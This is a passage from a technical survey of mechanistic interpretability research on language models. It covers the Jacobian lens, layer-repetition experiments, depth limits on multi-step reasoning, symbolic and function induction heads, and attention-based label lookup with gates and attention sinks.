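Attention patterns show which tokens a model draws information from, but not what it has computed by a given layer. Gurnee's group at Anthropic tried to read this with a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change in the residual stream would alter the final layer's activations, at the current token and later ones, and averages this over a thousand prompts. The resulting matrix translates activations at that layer into the form the unembedding matrix takes as input, a step whose absence is the main weakness of the logit lens.

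The group gave Claude Opus 4.5 the expression (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which it had to answer immediately. In the lens output, the intermediate result 21 ranked first at about 71 per cent of the model's depth. The next intermediate result, 42, replaced it about 8 per cent later, and the answer, 49, ranked first only in the last layers. Activation patching confirmed that these were the depths at which the numbers affected the answer.

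The lens also lets a researcher swap one concept for another. When a prompt asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" inside the model changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions like this, swaps produced the intended new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept worked in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so the model was not merely storing "8" together with "spider".

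Gurnee and colleagues call the readable part of the activations a workspace, because many later components can use what it contains. In Sonnet 4.5, it runs from about 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. In earlier layers the lens shows mostly noise, and in later layers mostly the next token. They suppressed the ten strongest concepts at each position, apart from likely output tokens. When they did this over a wide enough range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell close to zero, but performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. Performance on mathematics problems fell less when the model could write out its steps than when it had to answer directly.

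The workspace's apparent starting point might be an artifact of the lens. To check, the group fed the model a blend of two countries' input vectors and tracked the activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations changed gradually as the blend changed. From about 38 per cent of the depth, they represented one country or the other, which makes it more likely that the boundary is real.

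The lens works poorly for small numbers, which matters for number games. Swapping small number words rarely worked, either because the model handles small numbers outside the workspace or because the lens uses the wrong directions for them. If a researcher can't find the move "3" with this lens, the model may still have already chosen it.

### Are there reasoning layers?

In *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025) claim that early and middle layers support recall in the Qwen, LLaMA and Mistral families, while deeper layers and certain MLP pathways support reasoning. But the experiments they describe use only Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and they list LLaMA and Mistral among the models they plan to study next.

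Their dataset had 30 recall prompts and 30 reasoning prompts. Some of the reasoning prompts were puzzles in which the model had to infer the grammar of a language such as Chickasaw from a few translated sentences, which does test learning from the prompt. Others stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in, but a model can answer that from memory.

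Disabling the components associated with recall lowered recall accuracy by 15 per cent and reasoning accuracy by 2 per cent. Disabling those associated with reasoning lowered recall accuracy by 3 per cent and reasoning accuracy by 14 per cent. Random ablations of equal size lowered accuracy by about 2 per cent. This suggests some separation, although 15 per cent of 30 prompts is only four or five answers. The evidence about depth is weaker: the text places reasoning in layers 17 to 27 of 28, but the layers that consistently favoured reasoning in cross-validation were 1, 2 and 18, while layers 17, 19 and 25 consistently favoured recall.

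Running some layers twice or leaving them out can also test the idea. In *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, David Ng (dnhkng, 2026) reported that repeating a block of seven middle layers in Qwen2-72B improved its score on every benchmark of a public leaderboard. Repeating one layer did nothing, and repeating too many made the model worse. He concluded that training forms circuits that work only as a whole.

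Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, repeated or skipped every contiguous block of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers and tested the model on part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. Repeating layers 18 to 22 helped most. Repeating or skipping a block that crossed layer 6 made accuracy collapse, while skipping layers after 25 did little harm. Most of the blocks that could be repeated or skipped with little harm had layers that gave similar predictions. This allows a simpler explanation than Ng's, which is that a model can reuse a block if the block's output is similar enough to its input, whether or not the block is a circuit.

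In six models, the group also searched for the best combination of skips and repeats for each question. Harder questions needed more repeats, which fits the idea that they need more computation. But when a combination corrected a wrong answer, undoing any one of its changes usually brought the error back. On MMLU-Pro, the corrections also tended to depend on the right answer's position in the list instead of its content. A corrected answer is therefore weak evidence that the model reasoned for longer.

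Other experiments of this kind disagree about which layers matter. Eyal, Dershowitz and Bar (2025), in *Layer Duplication in LLMs*, found that duplicating the first layers often helped, although they duplicated only the attention part. *Skip a Layer or Loop it?* (2025) reports that the best sequence of layers for a given input almost always keeps the earliest layers and most often skips middle ones, though the pattern is less regular in larger models. So the middle layers appear to be both the best to repeat and the easiest to skip.

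Redundancy between neighbouring layers could explain some of this. *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B with eight layers skipped kept 94 per cent of its accuracy on school mathematics problems when the skipped layers were spread out, but 40 per cent when they were allowed to be consecutive. LLaDA is a diffusion model, which fills in masked tokens over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, so these results may not apply to ordinary language models.

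The studies are easier to compare when layer numbers are converted into shares of the model's depth.

| Study | Model | Finding | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | The four families of heads | 45–71% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Heads that read facts and rules | 31–38% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Heads that combine them and choose | 53–94% |
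| Gurnee and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The workspace | 38–92% |
| Westerhoff and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | The best block to repeat | 50–61% |
| Fartale and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Layers that consistently favour reasoning | 4%, 7% and 64% |

In several models, computation that depends on facts or rules in the prompt happens mostly between about a third of the way through the model and its last few layers. Within that range, earlier steps of the computation tend to happen in earlier layers. Researchers have also described a three-stage layout in Llama3-70B and distinct layer bands in Qwen3-4B. But the range covers more than half of a model, its boundaries differ between models, and the same layers also do much that isn't reasoning. A component's depth is therefore a reasonable guide to where to look first, but it is poor evidence of what the component does.

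### Why depth sets a limit

Each layer works on the output of earlier ones, so a step that depends on another step's result has to take place later in the network. For example, to work out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 step by step, the model has to compute 21 before it can double it. A model with 36 layers has 72 stages, because each layer's MLP can use what its own attention heads have just added. If each step takes at least one stage, the model can't chain more than 72 steps before it produces a token.

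The practical limit is probably much lower. In Opus 4.5, the step from 21 to 42 took about 8 per cent of the model's depth. If every step used that much, the workspace would have room for six or seven steps, though one sum is weak evidence for this estimate.

The longest chain of dependent steps matters, not the total number of operations. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but a network could add them in pairs and finish in three rounds. A model may also avoid a chain by memorising the connection between a question and its answer. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes an experiment in which removing questions that could be answered with such shortcuts cut performance by nearly a factor of three.

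The same survey describes back-patching, a more direct test of the limit. The model fails some two-step questions because it completes the first step too late for the remaining layers to use the result. Biran and colleagues copied an activation from a later layer into an earlier one and reran the layers in between so that the model could attempt the second step again. This corrected some of the answers.

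Adding layers lets a model follow longer chains, but any fixed number of layers is too few for some problems, because their chains grow with the length of the input. Solving the take-away game backward involves such a chain, since whether a pile of 15 is winning depends on the smaller piles it can become, and those depend on still smaller ones. A model could avoid this limit by finding a pattern in the winning piles or by writing out intermediate steps, because each new token gets its own forward pass.

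### Positions to patch in the take-away game

For the take-away game, a researcher would patch the changed token and then each later token up to the final word, "take", where the model has to produce the move. The changed token might be "wins", replaced by "loses", or the pile size, changed from 6 to 7. Changing the permitted moves from 1, 2 or 3 to 1, 3 or 4 alters two digits, so the researcher should patch them together as well as separately. The rules come before the pile size, so the model can't compare moves for a pile of 5 until it reaches the token "5". A strong effect at "wins" in a middle layer would therefore show that the rule is available there, but not that the model has applied it. If the effect then moved directly to "take", the model would probably be working out the move only at the end, much as Gemma-2-9B waits for the question. If it appeared first at "5" or "counters",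 the model might be computing the move as soon as it reads the pile size. In the control pair with 19 counters, patching the rule digits should not change the answer.

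## Attention heads that work out an abstract rule from examples

The logic problem that Hong's group gave Gemma stated its rules in words. A prompt can also show only examples of a rule, in which case the model has to infer the rule before applying it. The best-described circuit for inferring a rule from examples handles a very simple one, about which of three tokens is a repeat.

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied this circuit in Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta. Each prompt contained two complete triples of tokens and an unfinished third, all following the same pattern, either ABA or ABB. The researchers chose the tokens at random and used new ones in every triple. The model completed the last triple correctly 95 per cent of the time. Psychologists had used similar patterns in 1999 to study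 rule learning in seven-month-old infants.

### One prompt, step by step

Take the prompt "lan mip lan, tor pel tor, dus kev". The pattern is ABA, so the next token should be *dus*. An ordinary induction head can't supply this answer, because *dus* and *kev* have not occurred before and there is no earlier continuation to copy. By the group's account, three kinds of attention heads produce it together:

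- Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, act at the third item of each complete triple. At the second *lan*, the query matches the key of the first *lan*, so the head attends there. The value it brings back contains the position of that token within the triple, not the token itself. The residual stream at the second *lan* now contains a record that amounts to "repeats the first item". The second *tor* gets the same record.
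- Symbolic induction heads, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the third item of each complete triple, pick up the record, and predict that the next token will also repeat the first item.
- Retrieval heads, in later layers, also act at the end of the prompt. They use the prediction to find the first item of the unfinished triple, and copy the token they find there, which is *dus*.

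If the pattern were ABB, the record would be "repeats the second item", and the retrieval heads would copy *kev*. The record works like a variable in algebra because it stays the same whatever tokens the triple contains.

### Telling a variable from a token

A head that carries the variable and a head that carries the token *dus* would both make the right answer more likely, so a simple patching experiment could fail to distinguish them. Yang's group separated them by copying activations from two different sources into the same kind of prompt. In the example, the patched prompt is always "lan mip lan, tor pel tor, dus kev".

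| Source of the copied activation | Rule in the source | Answer if the activation carries the rule | Answer if it carries the token |
|---|---|---|---|
| mip lan lan, pel tor tor, kev dus | ABB | *kev* | *dus* |
| lan mip lan, tor pel tor, kev dus | ABA | *dus* | *kev* |

When the source follows ABB, the right answer is *dus* in both prompts, and each complete triple ends in the same token in both, so copying a token across should change nothing. Copying the rule should make the model answer *kev*, which is wrong for both prompts. When the source follows ABA with the last two tokens swapped, copying a token should make the model answer *kev*, and copying the rule should change nothing.

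The causal mediation scores matched the proposed sequence. Copying the rule had an effect at the third items in early layers and at the end of the prompt in middle layers. Copying the token had an effect at the end of the prompt in later layers. When the group patched one head at a time, only a small share of heads had much effect in either test.

The attention patterns also agreed with the account. At the third item, the abstraction heads attended to the first item in ABA triples and to the second in ABB triples, more sharply in the prompt's second triple than in its first. The induction heads attended to the third items, and the retrieval heads attended to whichever item of the unfinished triple was about to be repeated.

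The group then compared the heads' outputs to the residual stream across four versions of each prompt, in which the same token played different roles. If a head's output contained only the variable, it would be similar whenever the role was the same, whatever the token. The abstraction and induction heads came close to this, while the retrieval heads' outputs were similar when the token was the same. But the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads also contained some information about the token, so their variables are not perfectly abstract. Yang and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why the content of a problem affects how well models reason about it.

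Finally, the researchers removed heads one after another, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For all three kinds of head, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead started with the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of them to have the same effect.

This is good evidence that the heads are necessary. Yang's group also call them sufficient, but only in the sense that patching them changes the answer as predicted while the rest of the model runs as usual. Hong's group used a stricter test on Gemma by fixing every head outside their circuit at its value from the altered prompt.

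### Function vectors

The symbolic induction heads are mostly different from the ordinary induction heads. Across Llama3-70B, the scores for the two kinds had a correlation of only 0.13. The symbolic induction scores correlated much more strongly, at 0.82, with a measure from research on function vectors.

A function vector is a single vector that can stand in for the examples in a prompt. The idea goes back to 2023, when Todd and colleagues introduced the name and Hendel and colleagues described something similar as a task vector. A researcher can make one as follows:

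1. Run the model on prompts that demonstrate a task, for example by pairing countries with their capitals, and save the output of each attention head at the last token.
2. Shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task. Patch in the saved output of one head at a time and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers.
3. Take the heads that restore it best, average each one's output over many correct prompts, and add the averages together.
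4. Add the resulting vector to the residual stream in a new run whose prompt contains no examples.

If the model then completes "Australia:" with "Canberra", the vector must have specified the task rather than the answer, because averaging over many prompts removes most of what is specific to any one of them.

Yang and colleagues take the correlation to mean that their symbolic induction heads are essentially the heads that produce function vectors. If so, the function vector would be the prediction of which variable comes next, at least in this task. But a correlation can't show that a function vector can do what the induction heads do.

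### What more examples change

Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, tested this directly and also studied what happens to the circuit as the prompt gets more examples. Llama3-70B is poorly suited to that question because it is already nearly perfect with two examples. Gemma 2-2B, a much smaller model, completes ABA triples correctly 17 per cent of the time after one example and 99 per cent after ten.

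All three kinds of heads were detectable with one example. In Gemma 2-2B, which has 26 layers, the abstraction heads that consistently ranked near the top are in layers 6 and 8, the induction heads in layers 12 to 15, and the retrieval heads in layers 18 to 22. As Wessel added examples, most of the top heads stayed the same and their scores rose. On ABB prompts, the leading induction head's score went from 0.9 with one example to 7.4 with ten.

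To test whether the circuit could already work with few examples, Wessel copied head outputs from a run with ten examples into a run with one or none. The results for ABA in Gemma 2-2B were as follows.

| Outputs copied from the ten-example run | Accuracy with one example | Accuracy with no examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 1% |
| Abstraction heads | 20% | not applicable |
| Induction heads | 71% | 31% |
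| Induction heads, from a prompt with different tokens | 54% | 23% |
| Retrieval heads | 67% | 18% |
| All of these kinds of heads | 88% | 56% |
| Randomly chosen other heads | 9% | under 1% |

With no examples, the prompt contains only two tokens and their separators. It has no complete triple, so there is no position where the abstraction heads can write their output. Copying in the outputs of 7 induction heads and 9 retrieval heads, of the model's 208 heads, still raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent. The model's answer for the same two tokens depended on whether the copied outputs came from an ABA or an ABB run.

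The figures for retrieval heads need careful reading because the two runs ended in the same unfinished triple, so the output of a retrieval head in the ten-example run contains the answer itself. Wessel argues that if the patch only supplied the answer, accuracy would have reached 99 per cent instead of 88. That isn't conclusive, because an incomplete copy of the answer would also give less than 99 per cent. The row for a prompt with different tokens is better evidence, because those outputs could not contain the answer but still raised accuracy from 17 to 54 per cent. In Llama 3.1-8B, outputs from a prompt with the same tokens and from one with different tokens both raised accuracy from 60 to 83 per cent.

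Copying the abstraction heads alone barely improved Gemma's accuracy. This may be because a prompt with one example has only one complete triple, and so only one position to improve, whereas the induction heads in the ten-example run could gather the same information from ten. Copying the abstraction heads helped the other two models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, much more, raising Qwen's accuracy from 27 to 57 per cent.

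Wessel then made a function vector for each rule from 29 heads and added it to runs with no examples. ABA accuracy in Gemma rose from 1 to 86 per cent, while a random vector of the same size left it at zero. With the retrieval heads ablated, adding the function vector gave only 13 per cent accuracy. This makes sense because the vector indicates which item to repeat, but the retrieval heads still have to fetch the token. With the induction heads ablated instead, accuracy was 65 per cent on ABA and stayed at 89 per cent on ABB. The vector could therefore replace the induction heads fully for ABB and partly for ABA.

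But Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this result. At its original size, the vector raised ABA accuracy to only 2 per cent. The experiment shows that the retrieval heads can act on this kind of signal, but not that they normally receive it at that strength or in that form.

### Learning to add one

A model can complete an ABA triple by copying a token from the prompt, but it can't solve off-by-one addition that way. After the examples 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, the model has to answer 3+3= with 7, which appears nowhere in the prompt. To do this, it has to work out the ordinary sum and then apply a change that it can infer only from the examples.

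Ye and colleagues used path patching in Gemma-2-9B between prompts with ordinary sums and prompts with altered ones. Working backward from the output, they found 18 attention heads in three groups, and they propose the following explanation. At the "=" in the example 1+1=3, the model has already computed 2 and predicted it as the next token, but the next token is 3. Eight previous-token heads attend from the 3 back to the "=" and record the discrepancy. At the last "=" of the prompt, six function induction heads attend to the answers in the examples, pick up this record and write "+1" into the residual stream.

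The remaining four heads, in the last two layers, seem to compare the two candidate answers. Overall, they push the model back towards the ordinary sum, and Ye's group say they don't fully understand why.

In this explanation, function induction heads work like ordinary induction heads, except that they copy a change to a number instead of a token. The explanation is probably incomplete. One function induction head is in layer 25, but the earliest previous-token head is in layer 29, so the head in layer 25 must get its information from somewhere else.

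To test the function induction heads, the researchers replaced their outputs with those from a run on ordinary sums. With 16 examples in the prompt, accuracy on off-by-one addition fell from 86 per cent to zero. The model gave the ordinary sum every time, so it could still add but no longer applied the rule shown in the examples. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect.

The group also added the heads' outputs to an unrelated prompt, "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally answer 3. One head raised the logit of the next number up, another raised all the digits greater than 3, and others lowered the logit of 3 itself or of 2. No single head produced a clean "+1", but nine of them together (the six plus three weaker ones) made 4 the favoured answer. A researcher who examined only one of these heads could easily misjudge its function.

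The 18 heads account for most of the effect of the off-by-one examples. On ordinary prompts, the logit of the ordinary sum was 7.17 higher than that of the altered one. On off-by-one prompts it was 1.26 lower, so the examples shifted the difference by 8.43. With the heads outside the circuit knocked out, the ordinary sum's logit on off-by-one prompts was still 0.56 higher on average. The circuit therefore reproduced (7.17 − 0.56) / 8.43, or 78 per cent, of the shift. Adding six weaker heads raised the figure to 89 per cent, which was just enough to give the altered sum the higher logit.

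### The same heads in other tasks

If the function induction heads served only off-by-one addition, they would be a curiosity. Ye and colleagues therefore ablated the same six heads in four other tasks:

- adding with a different error, such as 1+1=4;
- answering multiple-choice questions with the letter after the correct one;
- replacing each letter with the one two places later in the alphabet;
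- adding in base 8.

Accuracy fell substantially on all of these tasks. With the six heads ablated, the model still got right 12 per cent of the shifted multiple-choice answers and 36 per cent of the shifted letters. Ablating the three weaker heads as well reduced both figures to about zero. So the same small set of heads helps the model learn several different shifts, for letters as well as numbers.

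This ability reached its limit in base-8 addition. In base 8, 25+16 is 43 instead of 41, because the units add up to more than 7. The model has to adjust the ordinary answer when that happens and leave it alone otherwise. It left the answer alone in 93 of 100 problems that needed no adjustment. But it made the right adjustment in only 14 of 100 problems where the units digit had to change, and in 16 of 100 where both digits did. It had learned something like "add 2" from the examples, but mostly hadn't learned when to do it.

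These results appear to conflict with those of Yang's group. In Llama-2-7B, the function induction heads (layers 29 to 31) don't overlap with the ten heads that Todd's group identified as the main sources of function vectors (layers 9 to 16). But in Llama3-70B, the symbolic induction heads appeared to be essentially the same as the function-vector heads.

The two comparisons used different methods, however. Yang and colleagues measured function-vector effects on the ABA and ABB prompts themselves, while Ye's group used a list of heads that Todd's group had compiled from other tasks. Llama-2-7B also got only 6 per cent of the off-by-one sums right, so it is a weak basis for the comparison. Ye and colleagues suggest that function induction heads are a late form of the same mechanism, used when a model must first compute an intermediate result. That seems plausible, and it would mean that a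 function vector's location depends on the task.

### How training produces such heads

In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models about the size of GPT-2 small from scratch on short artificial sequences. In the main task, each prompt had one complete and one unfinished triple. Symbol abstraction heads like those in Llama3-70B developed in the early layers.

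The models did not develop symbolic induction or retrieval heads. Instead, they first stored the two tokens of the unfinished triple in separate sets of directions according to their roles. Over the middle layers, they then moved the token the rule required into the directions used to produce the output. Li and Webb suspect that a model needs a greater variety of rules, or more uncertainty about which rule applies, before it develops these heads, but they have not tested this.

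They mainly asked what makes a model learn the abstract rule instead of a shortcut. To measure this, they changed the activation at the third token of the complete triple by subtracting the average for one rule and adding the average for the other. The flip rate is the share of prompts on which the model then switched to the other rule's answer. A high flip rate indicates that the model represents the rule in a way that doesn't depend on particular tokens, and that it uses this representation.

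Variety in the training data made the largest difference. The flip rate rose from near zero with 200 training prompts to 100 per cent with 100,000. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two rules, it was 5 per cent when the models first became accurate, and with ten rules, which governed sequences of five tokens instead of three, it was 95 per cent. Models with small vocabularies eventually developed the abstract representation if training continued long after their accuracy levelled off.

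One experiment shows why accuracy alone would have been misleading. Li and Webb trained models with a 100-token vocabulary on data in which every token appeared only in the A role or only in the B role. The models were almost perfectly accurate on new prompts of the same kind but failed when the roles of the tokens were reversed. They had learned which tokens to repeat rather than the position to repeat, and their flip rate was near zero.

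The architecture mattered much less. Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling variables left the flip rate at 90 per cent or more. Even a network with only MLP layers and no attention reached 100 per cent. Attention heads are therefore one way to implement an abstract rule, and another model might produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

These were small models, each trained on one artificial task, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when a large model trains on most of the internet. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) reports that models with just two layers can also learn abstract templates. But variety doesn't always produce the desired ability. Ye's group trained a three-layer transformer on an even mixture of ordinary and off-by-one addition, and it got about half of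 each kind right. It apparently hadn't learned to tell from the examples in the prompt which kind to do.

### Was the circuit there already?

Wessel interprets the patching results as showing that examples amplify a circuit already in the weights. Any mechanism a model uses to learn from a prompt must already be in the weights, because in-context learning doesn't change them. But Wessel could be wrong that the model uses the same heads however many examples there are, and that additional examples mainly strengthen the signal passing through those heads.

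For ABA and ABB, the evidence mostly supports this. The leading heads in Gemma and Llama changed little as examples accumulated, and the later heads could use outputs from a ten-example run even when their own prompt contained no examples. Wessel also found the pattern in Gemma on a different task, continuing letter strings such as "a b c" to "a b d". The leading induction and retrieval heads were the same as for the triples, but the abstraction heads were different.

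The rising scores are weaker support than they seem, because a head's score depends on how strongly later components respond to it as well as on its own output. Qwen also fits the description less well. Its leading induction head scored 2.2 with one example, 3.5 with two and only 1.7 with ten, while other heads became more important. The additional examples seem to have spread the work over more heads in Qwen.

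Wessel acknowledges a more serious limitation, which comes from contrasting two rules. To complete either kind of triple, a model must also recognise that the text consists of triples and that it should continue the pattern. Patching between ABA and ABB can't detect components that do this for both rules, and some of them may start to contribute only after two or three examples. Wessel thinks these undetected components probably explain why patching reached 88 per cent, compared with 99 for ten real examples.

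Off-by-one addition suggests that, in some tasks, examples may do more than amplify what a circuit already does. The function induction heads are also active in ordinary addition, where they slightly favour the correct sum. When the examples are off by two instead of one, several of the heads produce a different output. The examples therefore change what these heads contribute, not only how strongly they contribute it.

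The model learns something from the prompt even though the circuit was already there. Similarly, a card player who hears that twos are wild tonight learns a new rule, even though she already has the skills to act on it. After reading two ABA triples, the model has new information about what comes next, which it holds in its activations until the prompt ends. This counts as in-context learning, but it is closer to choosing among rules the model can already represent than to building a new procedure.

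If learning from a prompt always works like this, a model can only learn rules that its existing components can represent, alone or in combination. The failures in base 8 look like an example of that limit, but the results don't show how restrictive it is. ABA and ABB are two settings of one simple copying rule, and "+1" is a small change to an operation the model knows well. It is still unknown whether a model can combine such components into a procedure it has never used, and a new game would be a much harder test than any of these tasks.

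### What these heads could do in the take-away game

If the prompt for the take-away game showed sample moves instead of stating the rule, such as "5 counters, take 1" and "6 counters, take 2", function induction heads might compute the answer as the number of counters minus 4. This gives the right move, 3, with 7 counters, but an illegal move, 5, with 9, so a researcher could use a pile of 9 to test whether the model relied on this shortcut. If the prompt states the permitted moves, retrieval heads could carry the number of counters to the end of the prompt, or copy the chosen move from the list of permitted ones. Heads that compare tokens, as the abstraction heads do, could perhaps check whether a number is on that list. But nothing in these studies suggests that such heads could evaluate a move by what the opponent would do next, since that depends on positions that aren't in the prompt.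 A model that really works out the move would need other components to do this.

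## When the work is spread over many heads

The circuits for deduction and for off-by-one addition each contain fewer than 20 attention heads. In the task with invented labels such as "foo" and "bar", about 90 heads look up the answer, and ablating any one of them hardly changes it. Gao and Gao traced how three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters do this task. Their most detailed results come from Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers with 32 heads each.

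### One prompt, step by step

Suppose a prompt has twelve examples, including "The train was late again → bar" and "What a lovely garden → foo", and ends with "My room smelled of damp →". The right answer is "bar". By Gao and Gao's account, the model finds it as follows:

1. In layers 10 to 23, about 20 writer heads attend from each label token back to the sentence before it and add that sentence's class to the residual stream at the label. The stream at the first "bar" then contains both the label and something like "complaint".
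2. At the final arrow, other heads work out the class of the new sentence. Two heads, in layers 22 and 23, do much of this.
3. About 90 reader heads in the upper layers attend from the final arrow to the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels.
4. Heads and MLPs in the last six layers use what the readers have collected to raise the logit of "bar".

Two other mechanisms regulate this lookup. A signal that depends on whether any label has appeared twice helps determine whether the readers attend to the labels at all. About two dozen heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the logit of the most recent label.

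Gao and Gao describe the labelled examples as a key-value memory in which each label token is an entry whose key is the class of the sentence and whose value is the label. A reader works much like an induction head, but it looks for an earlier sentence of the same class instead of an earlier copy of the same token.

### Separating the key from the value

If this account is right, changing the labels should affect the answer through the readers' values, and changing a sentence should affect it through their keys. Gao and Gao tested this by patching the keys or the values of the eight readers with the sharpest attention.

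| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change | Patching the eight readers' keys | Patching their values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange the two labels throughout | −7.18 nats | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Replace one sentence with one of the other class | −2.87 nats | −0.55 | +0.10 |

The results fit the prediction, although eight heads account for only part of each effect. Patching the values at the label tokens for all the heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86 per cent of the effect of swapping the labels. The corresponding patch for the changed sentence reproduced −2.35 of the −2.87 nats. Gao and Gao attribute that figure to the keys alone in their text, but their table lists it for keys and values together, so the comparison of eight readers is clearer evidence.

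Gao and Gao reproduced the −7.18 nats exactly by patching both keys and values at the label tokens in every layer, but this result shows nothing about the mechanism. The two prompts differ only at those tokens, so the patch replaces everything that the other positions could read differently, and it would also reproduce the effect exactly in an untrained network.

*Label Words are Anchors* (2023) had already proposed that label tokens gather information from the examples in early layers and later layers read it from there. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar idea in Gemma-2 2B by cutting connections between token positions so that each example's answer could draw only on that example's input, and the final position could draw only on those answers and the new input. On three of five tasks, the model kept at least 85 per cent of its normal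 accuracy. On the other two, capitalising words and naming countries' capitals, it kept less than 60 per cent.

Restoring connections between examples brought accuracy back to at least 90 per cent of normal on prompts with ten examples. In some tasks, the model evidently uses earlier examples to process later ones, particularly when a single example is ambiguous. A memory in which each entry depends only on its own sentence may therefore be a special case.

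### How much attention a matching entry gets

A reader's attention weights add up to 1, so the matching entries compete with every other token in the prompt. One important competitor is the first token. Many heads put their attention there when they have nothing else to fetch, which researchers call an attention sink. Gao and Gao express the share of a reader's attention that goes to matching entries as

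*m* = *n* *e*<sup>L</sup> / (*n* *e*<sup>L</sup> + (*N* − *n*) + *R*)

Here *N* is the number of entries and *n* the number that match. *L* is how much higher the reader scores a matching entry than one that doesn't match. Each non-matching entry has a weight of 1, and *R* is the combined weight of the sink and all the other tokens.

For a reader with *e*<sup>L</sup> = 4 and *R* = 10, twelve examples in two equal classes give six matching entries, so *m* = 24 / (24 + 6 + 10) = 0.6. With four equal classes, only three entries match, so *m* = 12 / (12 + 9 + 10), or about 0.39.

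The formula follows from the definition of attention. The substantive claim is that *L* and *R* stay the same for a given head when the prompt changes. Gao and Gao fitted them on twelve-example prompts with two to six classes, and the formula matched the measured share to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen and 124 of 125 in Llama. Without refitting, it predicted the share on prompts with only one entry per class with a median error of 0.07 in Qwen and 0.04 in Llama.

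Those errors make the formula look better than it is for many heads. Some readers put only a few hundredths of their attention on the matching entries, so an error of 0.07 can exceed the quantity being predicted. The formula's accuracy is more meaningful for the sharpest readers, which put 0.6 to 0.8 of their attention on the matching entries when there are two classes.

The prediction failed with eighteen examples. For the reader in the calculation above, nine matching entries out of eighteen should raise the share from 0.6 to 36 / 55, or 0.65. Gao and Gao had set a target in advance of a median error below 0.07, but the error was 0.15 in Qwen and 0.13 in Llama, and the formula predicted too much attention for more than 90 per cent of heads. One real reader put 0.18 of its attention on six matching entries and 0.19 on nine. Each head seems to have a roughly fixed amount of attention for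 matching entries, which more examples only divide further, and Gao and Gao could not explain why.

### A signal that opens the lookup

Most text contains no labelled examples, so a model that copied a label after every arrow would usually be wrong. Qwen retrieves the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six. It can also retrieve a label that appears only once if other labels in the prompt repeat, which suggests that it responds to repetition in the prompt as a whole.

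Gao and Gao found sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 that attend from each label to earlier copies of it. Heads in layers 20 to 23 then carry the resulting signal to the final arrow, where it is a single direction in the residual stream, which they call the gate. The gate makes the readers score the sink lower, which leaves more attention for the entries. In the worked example, if having no repeated labels raised *R* from 10 to 90, the matching entries' share would fall from 0.6 to 24 / 120, or 0.2.

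To test this, Gao and Gao added the gate direction to prompts in which no label repeated. In three strong readers, the sink's score fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats relative to the matching entries, so its weight relative to theirs fell by a factor of 6 to 38. A random direction of the same size changed the score by at most 0.2 nats.

Some of the gate's connections are still unknown. Ablating the sixteen repeat-detecting heads moved the signal only about halfway to its level in prompts without repeats, so something else must supply the other half. Removing the gate direction from the queries of twenty readers reduced its effect on the answer by only a quarter to a third. Gao and Gao could not identify the routes that carry the rest.

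In *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, Ran-Milo (2026) proves that a head that must sometimes do nothing can need an attention sink. In his task, a model outputs the average of the earlier tokens when it reaches a trigger, and zero everywhere else. A one-layer model with ordinary attention can do this accurately only if it puts nearly all its attention on the first token at every position without a trigger. If the attention weights don't have to add up to 1, a model can solve the task without a sink. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in trained models, where induction heads attend to the first token in ordinary text and become active when a sequence repeats.

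"Doing nothing" may not quite describe these heads, though. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes small models in which the sink's value shrinks almost to zero, so a head attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. In Qwen, however, replacing the first token's value with one from another prompt lowered the margin by 1.50 nats. The readers may attend to the first token by default, but what they copy from it still affects the answer.

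Gao and Gao also trained small transformers from scratch to see when a gate develops. When the matching label was always the right answer, the models learned the task without a gate. When the answer was unpredictable in prompts without repeated labels, a gate appeared in all four runs that learned the task. Large models may therefore have a gate because, in ordinary text, labels that never repeat predict the next one poorly.

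### Heads that oppose the latest label

Judged by the average margin alone, the brakes seem to work against the task. Ablating 24 of them in Qwen raised the margin by 1.39 nats, roughly tripling it, while ablating 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats.

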